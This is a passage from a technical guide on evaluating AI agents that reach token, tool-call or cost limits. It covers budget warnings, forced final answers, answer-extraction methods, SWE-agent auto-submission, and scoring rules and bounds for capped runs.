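The budget sentence made no clear difference compared with the neutral placebo sentence (−2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Without the placebo, it would have appeared to help by 4.4 points. Under a tighter limit of about one attempt, it did slightly worse than the neutral sentence (−4.2 points, interval −8.1 to −0.2). Reporting the remaining tokens at every turn didn't help either. Those agents solved 58.0% of tasks, compared with 58.7% for agents that received a neutral message equally often.

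It is unclear why a neutral sentence should add 7.2 points. Nabi and colleagues tested only one wording, and their main model was a small open one, qwen3-coder-30B. The more important limitation for other evaluations is that the agent wrote a complete program on every turn, so it always had an attempt on record. A warning therefore could not prompt it to stop searching and answer.

Search agents do have to make that decision, and studies of them have found gains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents advice on how to search at different budget levels and showed them their used and remaining tool calls after every tool response. With 100 calls allowed per tool, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with this display and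 ten calls per tool (12.8%) as it did without the display and with 100 calls per tool (12.6%).

These gains are small, and without a placebo it is hard to tell how much the numbers contributed. At the higher limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains also can't have come mainly from answering in time. Without the display, it used about 14 of its 100 allowed searches on average, and more than 50 on fewer than 1% of BrowseComp questions. Liu and colleagues argue that such agents stop too early because they don't know how much budget is left.

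The effect was much larger in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the search tool sometimes failed. On 292 factual claims to check, with eight actions per claim, telling Qwen2.5-7B its budget raised average success from 56.6% to 71.9%. When the tool never recovered, success rose from 12.7% to 38.4%. With a different cue, labelled "permit", the average was 55.7%, which suggests that the budget information itself helped, not just the extra text.

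A warning does not make an agent good at managing its budget, though. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need. Across five frontier agents, task skill correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the quality of these predictions. Stopping runs early based on such predictions still saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs.

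*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) varied the budget. On questions that required an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 used the tool in 3 of 115 cases under the loosest budget and in none under the tightest. On questions answerable with cheap evidence, a looser budget raised Gemini's use of the tool from 1.4% to 19.4%.

A warning probably matters less when the harness forces an answer, because part of the warning's benefit is that it gets agents to submit something before the run ends, which a forced answer also does. An evaluator can test this by running all four combinations of warning and forced answer, with a neutral sentence replacing the warning in runs without one. If that is too expensive, the warning should at least match actual use and have the same wording for every model.

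### What a forced answer is worth

How much an agent loses by answering early depends on what its next calls would have found. *ToolGate* (2026) measured this for agents that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The agents had to choose an option immediately before and after each tool call. The call changed a wrong choice into a correct one 11.8% of the time and a correct choice into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. In the remaining 78.3% of cases, it did not change the choice.

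Stopping one call early would thus have lowered these agents' scores by about two points on average. But the runs were short, with fewer than three calls each. Stopping an agent halfway through a 100-call search may lower its score much more, because several calls that don't change the answer individually may be needed to reach one that does.

Forcing an answer also adds correct guesses, so its benefit is easiest to overestimate on questions with few options. If 40 of 100 runs reach the limit and the agents know nothing useful, guessing between two companies gives about 20 correct answers, and guessing among ten options gives about four. On PowerBench, where every field of the JSON has to be right, guessing gives almost none.

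Evaluators could let the model answer "I don't know", but this makes sense mainly when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a wrong answer and a missing one both score zero, as on FrontierMath, a model that says it doesn't know loses its chance of a lucky guess and gains nothing.

Ye used both approaches in one study. In a separate test of what the models remembered about company revenues, Ye let them answer "UNKNOWN" and told them not to estimate, because guesses would have contaminated the measurement. For the final decision, Ye allowed only A or B, because the analysis needed a choice from every run. Ye also required citations for a voluntary submission but not for a forced choice, so a forced answer could rest on less evidence.

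If an evaluator needs an answer from every run but also wants to know which answers are guesses, the final message can ask for the best available answer and, in a separate field, whether the evidence was sufficient. The grader scores only the answer. The second field reports the model's own judgment, so the evaluator should check it against accuracy before relying on it.

### Closing the reasoning of a model that runs out of tokens

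A related problem occurs without any tools. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the limit on output tokens usually covers both. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the response ends without an answer. Huang and colleagues gave their reasoning models 65,536 output tokens per response because smaller limits had cut off code in the middle of an expression.

A larger allowance makes this rarer. To get an answer from the responses that still run out, the harness can close the reasoning itself:

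1. It sets a threshold for the reasoning that leaves enough tokens for an answer.
2. When the reasoning reaches the threshold, it stops the generation.
3. It appends a short sentence to the effect that time is up and the answer must follow.
4. It adds the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning.
5. It lets the model continue from that point, so that the next thing the model writes is the answer.

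Whether closing the reasoning is worthwhile depends partly on how the benchmark is scored. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to diagnose a disease from up to eight microscope images, all included in the prompt. In one task, the model sees the same ten possible diagnoses in ten different orders, and the case counts as correct only if the model is right every time.

Under such a rule, even if only 2% of responses ended without an answer, independently of one another, about 18% of cases would fail because at least one answer was missing.

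The method requires the evaluator to stop the model's reasoning and add text to it. This is straightforward with open models run on the evaluator's own machines, but many commercial services hide the reasoning and don't let users continue it. With those services, the evaluator can raise the output limit, lower the reasoning effort or ask for the answer in a new message.

Closing the reasoning interrupts the model's thinking, whereas switching off the tools only ends its search for evidence. A model stopped in the middle of a calculation may give whichever candidate it considered last. Both problems can occur in one run if the agent reaches its tool-call limit and then spends the whole final turn reasoning. The harness can close the reasoning in that case too, but should log the answer under its own label, since the agent had finished neither gathering evidence nor thinking it through.

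## Extracting an answer from the transcript

A harness can force an answer only during the run. If a run ended without a submission, or the model answered in the wrong form, the evaluator can try to extract an answer from the stored transcript. Evaluators call three different methods of doing this "parsing", and the methods differ in who supplies the answer.

| Technique | What happens | Who supplies the answer | Main risk |
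|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A program searches the text for a pattern, such as the last number | The original model, if it meant the matched text as its answer | The rule matches something else, or overlooks the answer |
| Second model | Another model reads the transcript and names the answer | Either model, and it is hard to tell which | The second model solves the task itself |
| Replay | The original model continues the transcript from an opening answer tag | The original model, after the run has ended | Missing answers turn into guesses |

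A fixed rule and a second model both parse existing text into something the grader can check. A replay produces new text, so it is closer to a late forced answer.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is cheap, gives the same result every time and has no knowledge of its own to add. But reasonable rules can disagree widely about the same text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a handbook on running and evaluating language models, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once and then applied three rules to the stored responses:

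| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed responses that gave their final value somewhere other than at the marker. The phrase rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic. It uses the last number when none of its patterns match, so whenever it got an answer wrong that the last-number rule got right, a pattern had matched the wrong text.

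The last-number rule did best here, but that result may not hold for capped runs, because nearly all of these responses were probably complete. When Verma ran the same model with the same output limit in another experiment, only 3% of responses reached the limit. A complete solution tends to end with its result, whereas a capped run can end with a year, a page number or a file size.

Suppose an agent has to find out how much a customer owes after refunds. The customer has had no refunds, and the correct answer is $1,840. Two runs reach the tool-call limit with these last messages:

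- "The invoices come to $1,840. Next I'll check for refunds."
- "The customer owes $1,840 after refunds, based on 12 invoices."

The last-number rule extracts 1,840 from the first message and marks the run correct, although the agent hadn't finished. The number was an intermediate result, and the agent would have written the same thing even if there had been a $200 refund. The second agent had finished, but the rule extracts 12 from its message and marks the run wrong.

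A rule can avoid some of these errors by returning nothing when the text is ambiguous. One of the extractors in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) accepts a match only if it is the only one in the response. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026), a study of collaborating models, prioritizes explicit final-answer markers near the end and returns an invalid result if no pattern matches. Its test suite includes responses that mention "yes" or "no" in passing, to check that the extractor doesn't mistake the word for an answer. With agents, the rule should search only the model's own messages, since a web page or the task instructions may well contain the words "the answer is".

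Parsing failures affect some models more than others. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, counts responses without a readable answer separately from responses that ran out of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash had far more failed responses than any other model, mostly because the parser found no valid answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 38% at medium difficulty and 40.5% at hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. Unreadable answers probably explain much of that shortfall. The same model also had trouble with Ye's text format for forced answers.

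Even a correctly extracted answer can lose credit if the grader fails to match it to the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates extraction failures from matching failures and finds that scoring with fixed patterns understates the accuracy of many models. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors. The Gemma 3 models mostly kept to the format but still lost a lot of credit because their answers were too wordy to match, a problem that fixing only the parser would not solve.

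### The last number as a fallback

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* uses a last-number rule only when a stricter rule fails. Its arithmetic test measured how often agents adopted altered numbers returned by a code tool. The agent had to give its result on a line marked "FINAL ANSWER". After 50 tool calls, the harness switched off the tools and required an answer.

If the answer line is missing or unreadable, the grader takes the last number in the stored output. A number that matches the true result counts as correct, and one that matches any altered number from the run counts as adoption. Any other number goes into a separate category, and an output with no usable number counts as a parse failure.

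The test covered 14 models and 300 problems, with three repetitions at each of two levels of alteration, for a total of 25,200 runs. There were 237 parse failures and 26 errors from model providers. The study counted all of these as runs in which the agent did not adopt the altered number. They make up about 1% of the runs, so excluding them would raise the average adoption rate of about 30% by only 0.3 points. The effect on a single model could be larger. Each model had 1,800 runs, so if all the parse failures came from one model, they would make up 13% of its runs.

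Counting a missing answer as wrong lowers the score in a test of ability, but here the rate measures an unwanted behavior, so counting a missing answer as "did not adopt" makes the model look more reliable. In a test for harmful behavior, the same convention would make an agent that often fails to answer appear safer than it is.

The fallback can also make the opposite error, counting an agent as having adopted an altered result that it rejected. If the agent writes "I don't trust the tool's result of 512.3" and gives no answer line, the fallback takes the last number, 512.3, as the agent's answer.

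A strict marker isn't completely reliable either. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the grader found an adopted number in 87 stored outputs, but only 37 contained a distinct answer addressed to the user. Four of the other 50 had gone through the last-number fallback. In the remaining 46, the grader had evidently found an answer line in text that a user might never have seen. All 50 stayed in the study's main adoption counts.

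### Letting a second model read the transcript

A second model can handle varied wording and often tell an intermediate result from a conclusion. It would probably get both invoice messages right. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, checked 100 extractions by a second model and found that 98 to 99% were accurate. In the one clear error, the original model revised part of its answer midway and the second model missed the change. Agents often revise their answers, so such errors may be more common in long transcripts.

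The check was also less thorough than the number suggests. A first evaluator flagged five extractions, and a person then reviewed those five and ten others. Any errors the first evaluator missed in the remaining 85 would have gone undetected.

The more serious problem is that a second model used to extract the answer may be able to answer the question itself. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sends GPT-4o-mini both the multiple-choice question and the response, and uses the letter it returns even if a fixed rule has found a different one. When a response breaks off before choosing an option, GPT-4o-mini can choose one by answering the question itself.

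*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one model extracted fields from documents and a second model received the same documents along with the extracted values. The second model's values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first. The system was designed to produce this improvement, but in an agent evaluation, the 7.2-point gain would be wrongly credited to the agent rather than to the model that extracted its answer.

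A second model may also add far more wrong answers than correct ones. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) had language models supply facts for a knowledge base and used a fixed rule to pull names and numbers out of their responses. In one version, a language model took over whenever the rule found nothing. This raised recall, the share of the correct facts found, from 0.300 to 0.310, but precision, the share of extracted facts that were correct, fell from 0.268 to 0.101. For every 1,000 facts to be found, that means about ten more correct ones and 1,940 more wrong ones. The responses the rule couldn't read evidently contained few correct facts.

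Evaluators can reduce these risks by giving the second model the required answer format but not the question, and by letting it reply that the transcript states no answer. They can also require it to quote the agent's answer word for word, and have a program check that the quote appears in the agent's own messages. This check rules out answers that the second model invented, but it doesn't prove that the agent meant the quoted words as its final answer.

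### Replaying the run from an answer tag

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* introduces Sieve, a search tool that lets agents filter web pages by their titles, headings and other fields and then read single sections. The study compares it with several alternatives, including the usual method of searching and then opening whole pages. Every agent had at most 100 steps. Some were still using tools when they reached the limit and left no answer to score, and the share of such empty runs differed between the tools being compared. The study therefore tried to recover answers from them:

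1. Take the runs that ended without a scorable answer.
2. Load the transcript as it stood at the end of the run.
3. Begin the model's next message with an opening answer tag, so that it can only continue with an answer and cannot call a tool.
4. Save the result in a separate overlay, leaving the original records unchanged.
5. Do all this before judging the answers and comparing the systems, because recovered answers can change the ranking.

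The procedure produced an answer, right or wrong, in about 93% of the runs to which the study applied it. The description of the procedure doesn't include the accuracy of the recovered answers. If one in ten were right, replaying 100 empty runs would add about 93 answers, of which about nine would be correct.

The original model supplies these answers, so no outside knowledge enters the score. But unlike in a live final turn, the model can't reason about its evidence before it answers, and the opening tag leaves it little room to say that it doesn't know. A replay also requires the evaluator to write part of the model's message, as closing a model's reasoning does. The study could do this because it ran open models on its own servers.

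The separate overlay allows every condition to be scored with and without the recovered answers. But the study completed the recovery for all conditions only on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult web questions. On the two Wikipedia collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it completed the recovery for the baselines that open whole pages, but not for Sieve or the other tools that fetch sections.

If the published Wikipedia scores include recovered answers, Sieve's lead over the baselines may be understated, because Sieve's own answers were not recovered. Search–Fetch, which also reads single sections but has no field filter, did not have its answers recovered either, but its comparison with Sieve may still be biased in Sieve's favor. On MuSiQue, Search–Fetch averaged 53.0 model calls per question and Sieve 32.6, so Search–Fetch probably reached the limit more often. Some of Sieve's lead (29.2%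 against 24.6%) may therefore come from Search–Fetch's missing answers rather than from worse searching.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the recovery was complete, Sieve led the best whole-page baseline by 0.7 points, or about six questions. Recovered answers could easily create or remove a lead of that size.

The researchers also introduced an early-stop rule partway through the project, so only later conditions used it. Once a conversation fills 90% of the context window (about 118,000 tokens for the main model), the harness prompts the agent for a final answer instead of letting the run continue until it overflows. Agents under the rule got this request during the run, with room to reply, while agents without it could run out of space and depend on the replay. Each run's configuration file records whether the rule was active, so a comparison can at least be limited to runs with the same setting.

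Changes to a fixed parser are much easier to apply evenly. When its extractor was too narrow for some yes-or-no answers, *SEPAL* corrected it for all methods and rescored every affected stored response without generating new ones. A replay can also be extended to the remaining conditions later if the transcripts and the exact model are still available. An early-stop rule changes the run itself, so to apply one to older runs, the evaluator would have to cut their transcripts at the 90% mark and ask for an answer from there, or run the agents again.

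### Validating a parser

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) gives two criteria for judging a parser. A parser is sound if everything it returns is the answer the model intended, and complete if it returns something whenever the response contains a clear answer. In a manual check of 500 responses, the paper's parser extracted a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases. Its last resort, searching the final lines for a number, did so in 8.7%.

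That search handled only 4.2% of the responses, or about 21, so the 8.7% is a very rough estimate based on about two errors. Capped runs rarely contain a properly marked answer, so most extractions from them might depend on a last resort like this. The evaluator therefore needs to check a sample of capped runs specifically.

The parser should also have no access to the correct answer. Srivastava and colleagues describe a validation step for division problems that accepts a number only if it is close to the true result. If their code follows this description, the parser treats a wrong answer as unreadable. They also exclude unreadable responses from the accuracy calculation, so the score may omit some wrong answers.

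A sound check could go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of capped runs from each agent.
2. Have a person read each transcript, without seeing the parser's output or the correct answer, and record the answer the agent gave, or "none".
3. Grade these hand labels and the parser's output against the correct answers.
4. For each agent, count the false credits (runs graded correct although the agent did not give the right answer) and the misses (runs graded wrong although it did).
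5. Correct the parser, score all stored runs again with the new version, and check it on a fresh sample.

Suppose an evaluator labels 50 capped runs from each of two agents:

| | Runs where the agent gave the right answer | False credits | Misses | Runs the parser graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Agent B | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 24 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

The parser misgraded 11 runs, even though its total of 23 is nearly correct. It also makes two equally good agents appear 22 points apart on their capped runs.

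A single agreement rate can hide errors in the same way. In the web-search part of *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a model that judged whether agents had adopted false information agreed with human labels in 197 of 200 cases. The three disagreements were all adoptions that the model missed, about one in ten of the 31 in the sample. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) collected 1,200 human labels to compare fixed rules with a model as judge, but it summarized the comparison as correlations, which don't show whether a method tends to give too much credit or too little.

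Small samples can't rule out rare errors. If an evaluator finds no false credits in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

If the parser is a second model, the evaluator should also test whether it supplies knowledge of its own. Three changes to the transcripts can reveal this:

- **Swap the transcript.** Give the second model the question it would normally see, but with a transcript from an unrelated question. It should report that there is no answer. If it names the right one more often than chance allows, it is answering from its own knowledge.
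- **Remove the answer.** Delete every statement of the answer but leave the evidence. If the second model still names the right answer, it is drawing the conclusion on the agent's behalf.
- **Plant an error.** Replace a clearly stated right answer with a wrong one. A faithful extractor returns the wrong answer.

Swapping transcripts also helps test fixed rules. A rule that takes the last number in the transcript will sometimes match the correct answer by luck even when applied to an unrelated transcript, especially if the answers are small whole numbers. The rate of these matches gives a rough estimate of how often the rule gives credit by accident.

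## Submitting unfinished patches and files

An evaluator has to extract an answer from the transcript only if the task requires an answer in words. An agent that repairs a program or cleans a data set leaves its work on disk, so the grader can check the files without further output from the model.

Suppose an agent has to write a table of monthly revenue to a file and reaches its tool-call limit while double-checking the totals. The run scores zero under a hard stop, but with auto-submission the grader compares the file with the reference table as usual.

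The score for an unfinished file depends on the grading rule. A table with nine correct months out of twelve gets 75% if the grader scores each month separately, and zero if it requires the complete table. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software repair tasks from 12 Python projects, counts a task as resolved only if the repaired program passes all the specified tests. It gives no partial credit for an incomplete repair, so auto-submission helps mainly when the agent has finished the repair but hasn't submitted it.

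### How SWE-agent submits for the agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source harness of the same name that submits unfinished work automatically. The agent works in a copy of the program's code and issues one command per turn. Its submit command runs a short script that collects all changes into a patch (a file listing the lines added and removed) and then prints a marker. The harness ends the run when it finds the marker in the output. The script doesn't run any tests, so the agent can't learn from submitting whether its repair works.

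A walkthrough of the code by Phung (2026), also titled *SWE-agent*, describes what happens when a run ends in some other way. The harness runs the submit command itself, allows it ten seconds, and stores the patch together with the reason for the stop. If even this fails, it stores an empty patch. Several events trigger the procedure:

- The run exceeds its cost limit ($3 by default) or its limit on total execution time.
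- The conversation no longer fits in the context window.
- Commands time out five times in a row.
- The model repeatedly fails to produce a command that the harness can use.
- The sandbox crashes or the model provider stops responding.

When a whole batch reaches its separate spending limit, any unfinished run ends with nothing submitted. The evaluator should rerun those tasks, since the agent may have had most of its own budget left.

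Phung recommends auto-submission partly on the grounds that SWE-bench gives partial credit for a half-fixed bug, but it doesn't.

### Capped runs in the 2024 evaluation

Yang and colleagues gave each SWE-bench run a budget of $4 and counted successes separately for each kind of ending:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by the agent | 1,589 | 882 |
| Resolved | 266 (16.7%) | 206 (23.4%) |
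| Auto-submitted at the cost limit | 630 | 1,048 |
| Resolved | 20 (3.2%) | 35 (3.3%) |
| Reached the cost limit without any edits | 48 | 73 |

One more run per model ended early because the model's responses were malformed. The counts cover 2,268 of GPT-4 Turbo's 2,294 runs but only 2,004 of Claude's.

Auto-submission added 0.9 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 1.5 points to the score of Claude, which reached the limit more often. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's lead from 2.6 points to 2.0.

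Auto-submitted patches had a low success rate mostly because the agents reached the cost limit on tasks they couldn't solve, not because stopping them ruined good work. GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while the limit typically took effect after 30 to 40. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected that a larger budget would help little. That was reasonable for 2024 models, but McFadyen and colleagues later found that newer models keep improving on several benchmarks when given much larger budgets.

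### Exit statuses on SWE-Bench Pro

nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026), an analysis by a software company, covers SWE-agent runs from October 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each attempted 730 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Sonnet resolved 319 (43.7%) and GPT-5 resolved 265 (36.3%). nilenso's *Reference Tables* give the exit status of every run:

| How the run ended | Sonnet 4.5, patch | Sonnet 4.5, no patch | GPT-5, patch | GPT-5, no patch |
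|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean submission | 643 | 0 | 438 | 0 |
| Command timeout | 17 | 1 | 78 | 24 |
| Full context window | 2 | 0 | 63 | 9 |
| Total execution time | 3 | 1 | 18 | 13 |
| Cost limit | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unreadable responses | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Other error | 37 | 9 | 20 | 53 |
| No status | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 718 | 12 | 623 | 107 |

There is both a patch and an error in 75 of Sonnet's runs and 185 of GPT-5's. nilenso describes these as runs in which the agent produced a submission, but the harness almost certainly produced nearly all of those submissions. Phung's account of the code supports this, as does nilenso's own data, in which the agent issued a submit command in only 644 Sonnet runs and 443 GPT-5 runs. If every clean submission came from such a command, the agent issued one in at most one of Sonnet's 75 error exits and at most five of GPT-5's 185.

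Only some of these error exits are capped runs. If only the cost limit and the limit on total execution time count, Sonnet had 18 capped runs (2.5%) and GPT-5 had 32 (4.4%), including those without a patch. If a full context window also counts, Sonnet had 20 (2.7%) and GPT-5 had 104 (14.2%). A command that hangs is a different problem from reaching a limit, and a crash may not be the agent's fault.

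Some of GPT-5's trouble may come from a poor fit with the harness. About 20% of its steps were failed tool calls. It often tried to edit files with apply_patch, a command in OpenAI's own coding program but not in SWE-agent. Failed calls take up context and time, so they could have pushed some runs over a limit, though nilenso notes that their effect on the results is unknown.

Auto-submission also failed to save some work. GPT-5 edited existing source files in 642 runs, but only 623 runs ended with a patch. So in at least 19 runs, the agent made edits but the grader received no patch. The agent may have undone some of these edits, and a crashed sandbox may have kept the harness from collecting others. Saving the patch after every edit would protect against losing work in a crash.

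### How much of the score depends on auto-submission

nilenso's tables don't show how many of the patches from error exits resolved their task, but the totals set limits. Suppose a model resolved R of N tasks, and E of its patches came from error exits. For both models here, the score without credit for error exits must lie in this range:

(R − E) / N ≤ score ≤ R / N

The lower end of the range applies if every patch from an error exit was correct, and the upper end if none was. The range is 33.4% to 43.7% for Sonnet and 11.0% to 36.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5's range is much wider because a quarter of its runs ended in an error exit.

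Sonnet would probably still rank above GPT-5 without auto-submission. The ranges overlap, so GPT-5 could come out ahead, but only if Sonnet's 75 error exits had produced at least 55 more correct patches than GPT-5's 185, which is very unlikely.

The size of Sonnet's lead is less certain. Each row below makes the same assumption for both models about how often a patch from an error exit was correct, and then removes the credit for those patches:

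| Success rate of patches from error exits | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (same scores as published) | 43.7% | 36.3% | 7.4 points |
| One fifth of the rate for clean submissions | 42.7% | 33.5% | 9.2 points |
| Same as for clean submissions | 39.1% | 25.5% | 13.6 points |
| 100% | 33.4% | 11.0% | 22.5 points |

The second row roughly matches GPT-4 Turbo's results in 2024 and seems the best guess of the four. The comparison is loose because most of the 2024 stops came from a cost limit, whereas a hanging command can end a run at any time, even on a task the agent would have solved.

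Replacing these assumptions with a count requires no new runs. nilenso took the exit statuses from the stored run files and the results from a separate benchmark file, so anyone with both sources can match each task's exit status to its result.

### What the agent does last

Auto-submission preserves more work from agents, such as Sonnet, that finish editing early and spend the rest of the run checking. Three quarters of Sonnet's runs had made their last change to existing source code by 78% of the way through, compared with only about a quarter of GPT-5's. Sonnet used the remaining steps mostly to run tests and clean up, often rerunning tests that had already passed.

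More than three quarters of Sonnet's runs lasted longer than 60 steps, compared with fewer than half of GPT-5's. If the evaluator had stopped runs at 60 steps and discarded unsubmitted work, Sonnet could have scored at most about 25%, assuming the agents behaved the same way up to that point. A typical Sonnet run lasted 78 steps but made its last edit around step 48, so this rule would mainly have penalized Sonnet for testing its work. Automatically submitting the files at step 60 would have kept many of its finished repairs.

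An agent that reaches the limit while still editing may leave the program worse than it was at the start. If it has renamed a function in one file but not yet in the files that use it, the program may crash and fail tests that it passed before.

### Grading an earlier state

An agent's last state isn't always the best one it reached. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for correct repairs that agents later spoiled. They ran seven models with SWE-agent on 500 SWE-bench tasks and examined 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, an intermediate edit shared more than half of its tokens with the reference patch before the agent overwrote or damaged that edit.

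Most of these edits only partially matched the reference patch, but 25 nearly matched it and five were identical. When Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five identical edits, all passed the full set of tests. Saving all 30 would have raised the average score across the 3,500 runs by at most 0.9 points. The true number of spoiled repairs could be higher, since a comparison with the reference patch can miss correct repairs that look different.

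Kim and colleagues studied failed runs in general, not capped runs specifically. They found that agents spoiled nearly correct edits about equally often in short and long runs, so there is no sign that capped runs are especially prone to this. In 266 failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch, and this pattern became more common as runs got longer. Auto-submitting such a run gives the grader little of the agent's work on that file.

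To grade an earlier state, the evaluator needs a way to choose it without looking at the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest freezing an edit once it passes the program's existing tests. This would have kept the five identical edits, but it could also freeze many wrong ones, because most existing tests pass before the agent has changed anything. In nilenso's data, 592 Sonnet runs had a clean test result after the last source edit, but only 276 resolved the task.

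The evaluator also shouldn't count the best of the saved states, because that would give the agent credit for extra attempts, as in McFadyen and colleagues' study. It is safer to score the last state and grade the earlier ones separately to find out how often agents spoil correct work.

Ending a run early can also be harmless. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues used experience from past repairs to decide when to stop an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the total cost of three agents by 19 to 55% without hurting their performance, so many of the later steps evidently added little. But their method chooses the stopping point based on the run itself, whereas a fixed limit may cut off an agent in the middle of an edit.

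### Whether unsubmitted work should count

The best argument for auto-submission is that a user whose coding agent runs out of budget still has the changed files and can test them. Lucky guessing is much less of a concern than with forced answers to multiple-choice questions, because a random change to a program will almost never fix a specific bug. The model also can't lose credit for formatting a final answer incorrectly, because it doesn't have to write anything more.

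On the other hand, the agent never judged the work finished. Someone who leaves an agent unattended needs to know when a patch is ready, and an agent that can't signal this is less useful even if its last patch happens to work. The patch may also contain test scripts and other temporary files that the agent would have deleted before submitting. Hidden tests may not detect these files, but a reviewer would have to remove them.

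The strength of this objection depends on how reliable the agent's judgment is, and a voluntary submission is only weak evidence that a patch works. At least 324 of Sonnet's 643 clean submissions on SWE-Bench Pro (50%) were wrong, a minimum that assumes all of its successes came from clean submissions. For GPT-5, the figure is at least 173 of 438 (39%). GPT-5 also often submitted without much checking. Nilenso's analysis found no clean test result after the last source edit in 218 of the 265 GPT-5 runs that resolved their task.

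Auto-submission seems the better choice for measuring what an agent can build. It also suits evaluations of dangerous capabilities, since a working exploit on disk is just as dangerous if the agent never submitted it. But if an evaluation measures whether an agent can complete a job unsupervised, a patch it never submitted should count as a failure, even if it passes the tests.

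## Scoring capped runs

After a fallback, some capped runs have an answer or a file to grade and others have nothing. The evaluator has to combine both kinds of run with the voluntary submissions in one score. The three common rules for doing this can rank the same two models differently.

### Three rules and a formula

The missing-as-zero score counts every run without a voluntary submission as wrong. The completed-only score leaves these runs out of the denominator. The third rule grades forced answers like any others, so a capped run is automatically wrong only if it has no readable answer. Huang and colleagues' benchmark of scientific laws uses this rule.

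Four quantities determine all three scores:

- v is the share of runs that end in a voluntary submission.
- a is the accuracy of those submissions.
- q is the share of capped runs that yield a readable answer.
- f is the accuracy of those answers.

```
missing-as-zero  =  v·a
completed-only   =  a
with fallback    =  v·a + (1 − v)·q·f
```

The last term is what the fallback adds over missing-as-zero. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 questions:

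| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary submissions | 190 | 140 |
| Right | 114 | 105 |
| Capped runs | 10 | 60 |
| Readable forced answers | 9 | 54 |
| Right | 3 | 16 |
| **Missing-as-zero score** | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| **Completed-only score** | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| **Score with fallback** | 58.5% | 60.5% |

The fallback adds 8 points (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.296) to model B's score but only 1.5 to model A's, because few of A's runs reach the limit. A leads by 4.5 points when missing answers count as zero, but B leads by 2 points with the fallback and by 15 when only completed runs count.

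The right score depends on what happens to unanswered questions in actual use. If nobody follows them up, missing-as-zero gives the share of questions that the agent answers correctly on its own. If the user takes whatever answer the agent can give at the limit, the score with fallback is more appropriate. The completed-only score measures how far a user can trust a submitted answer, but not how often the agent submits one.

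### When the order reverses

Let r = q·f, the share of capped runs that end in a right answer. If A leads under missing-as-zero, the fallback puts B ahead when B's additional gain exceeds A's lead:

(1 − v_B)·r_B − (1 − v_A)·r_A > v_A·a_A − v_B·a_B

In the example, 8.0 − 1.5 = 6.5 points, which is more than 4.5. If the fallback works equally well for both models and B has more capped runs, the condition becomes

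r > (v_A·a_A − v_B·a_B) / (v_A − v_B)

Here that is 0.045 / 0.25, or 18%. B actually gets a right answer from 27% of its capped runs and A from 30%. B still overtakes A because it has six times as many capped runs.

### Bounds when the outcomes are unknown

If the score is meant to measure what a model could do with enough calls, then the outcomes of capped runs are missing data. Without any assumption about them, the evaluator can only say that

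v·a ≤ accuracy ≤ v·a + (1 − v)

Counting every capped run as wrong gives the lower end of a model's accuracy range, and counting every one as right gives the upper end. The range is 57.0–62.0% for model A and 52.5–82.5% for model B, so B could be anywhere from 9.5 points behind A to 25.5 points ahead.

The econometrician Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives them from the fact that an overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities among observed and missing cases. The data give the weights and the first probability, but the second could be anything from 0 to 1. The width of the bound is therefore the share of missing cases. Adding questions doesn't narrow it, because the same share of the new runs will be missing. A confidence interval does narrow with more questions, so the two measure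 different kinds of uncertainty.

The completed-only score lies within the bounds and equals the accuracy that would result if capped runs succeeded exactly as often as completed ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially doubtful here because capped runs are the long ones, not a random sample.

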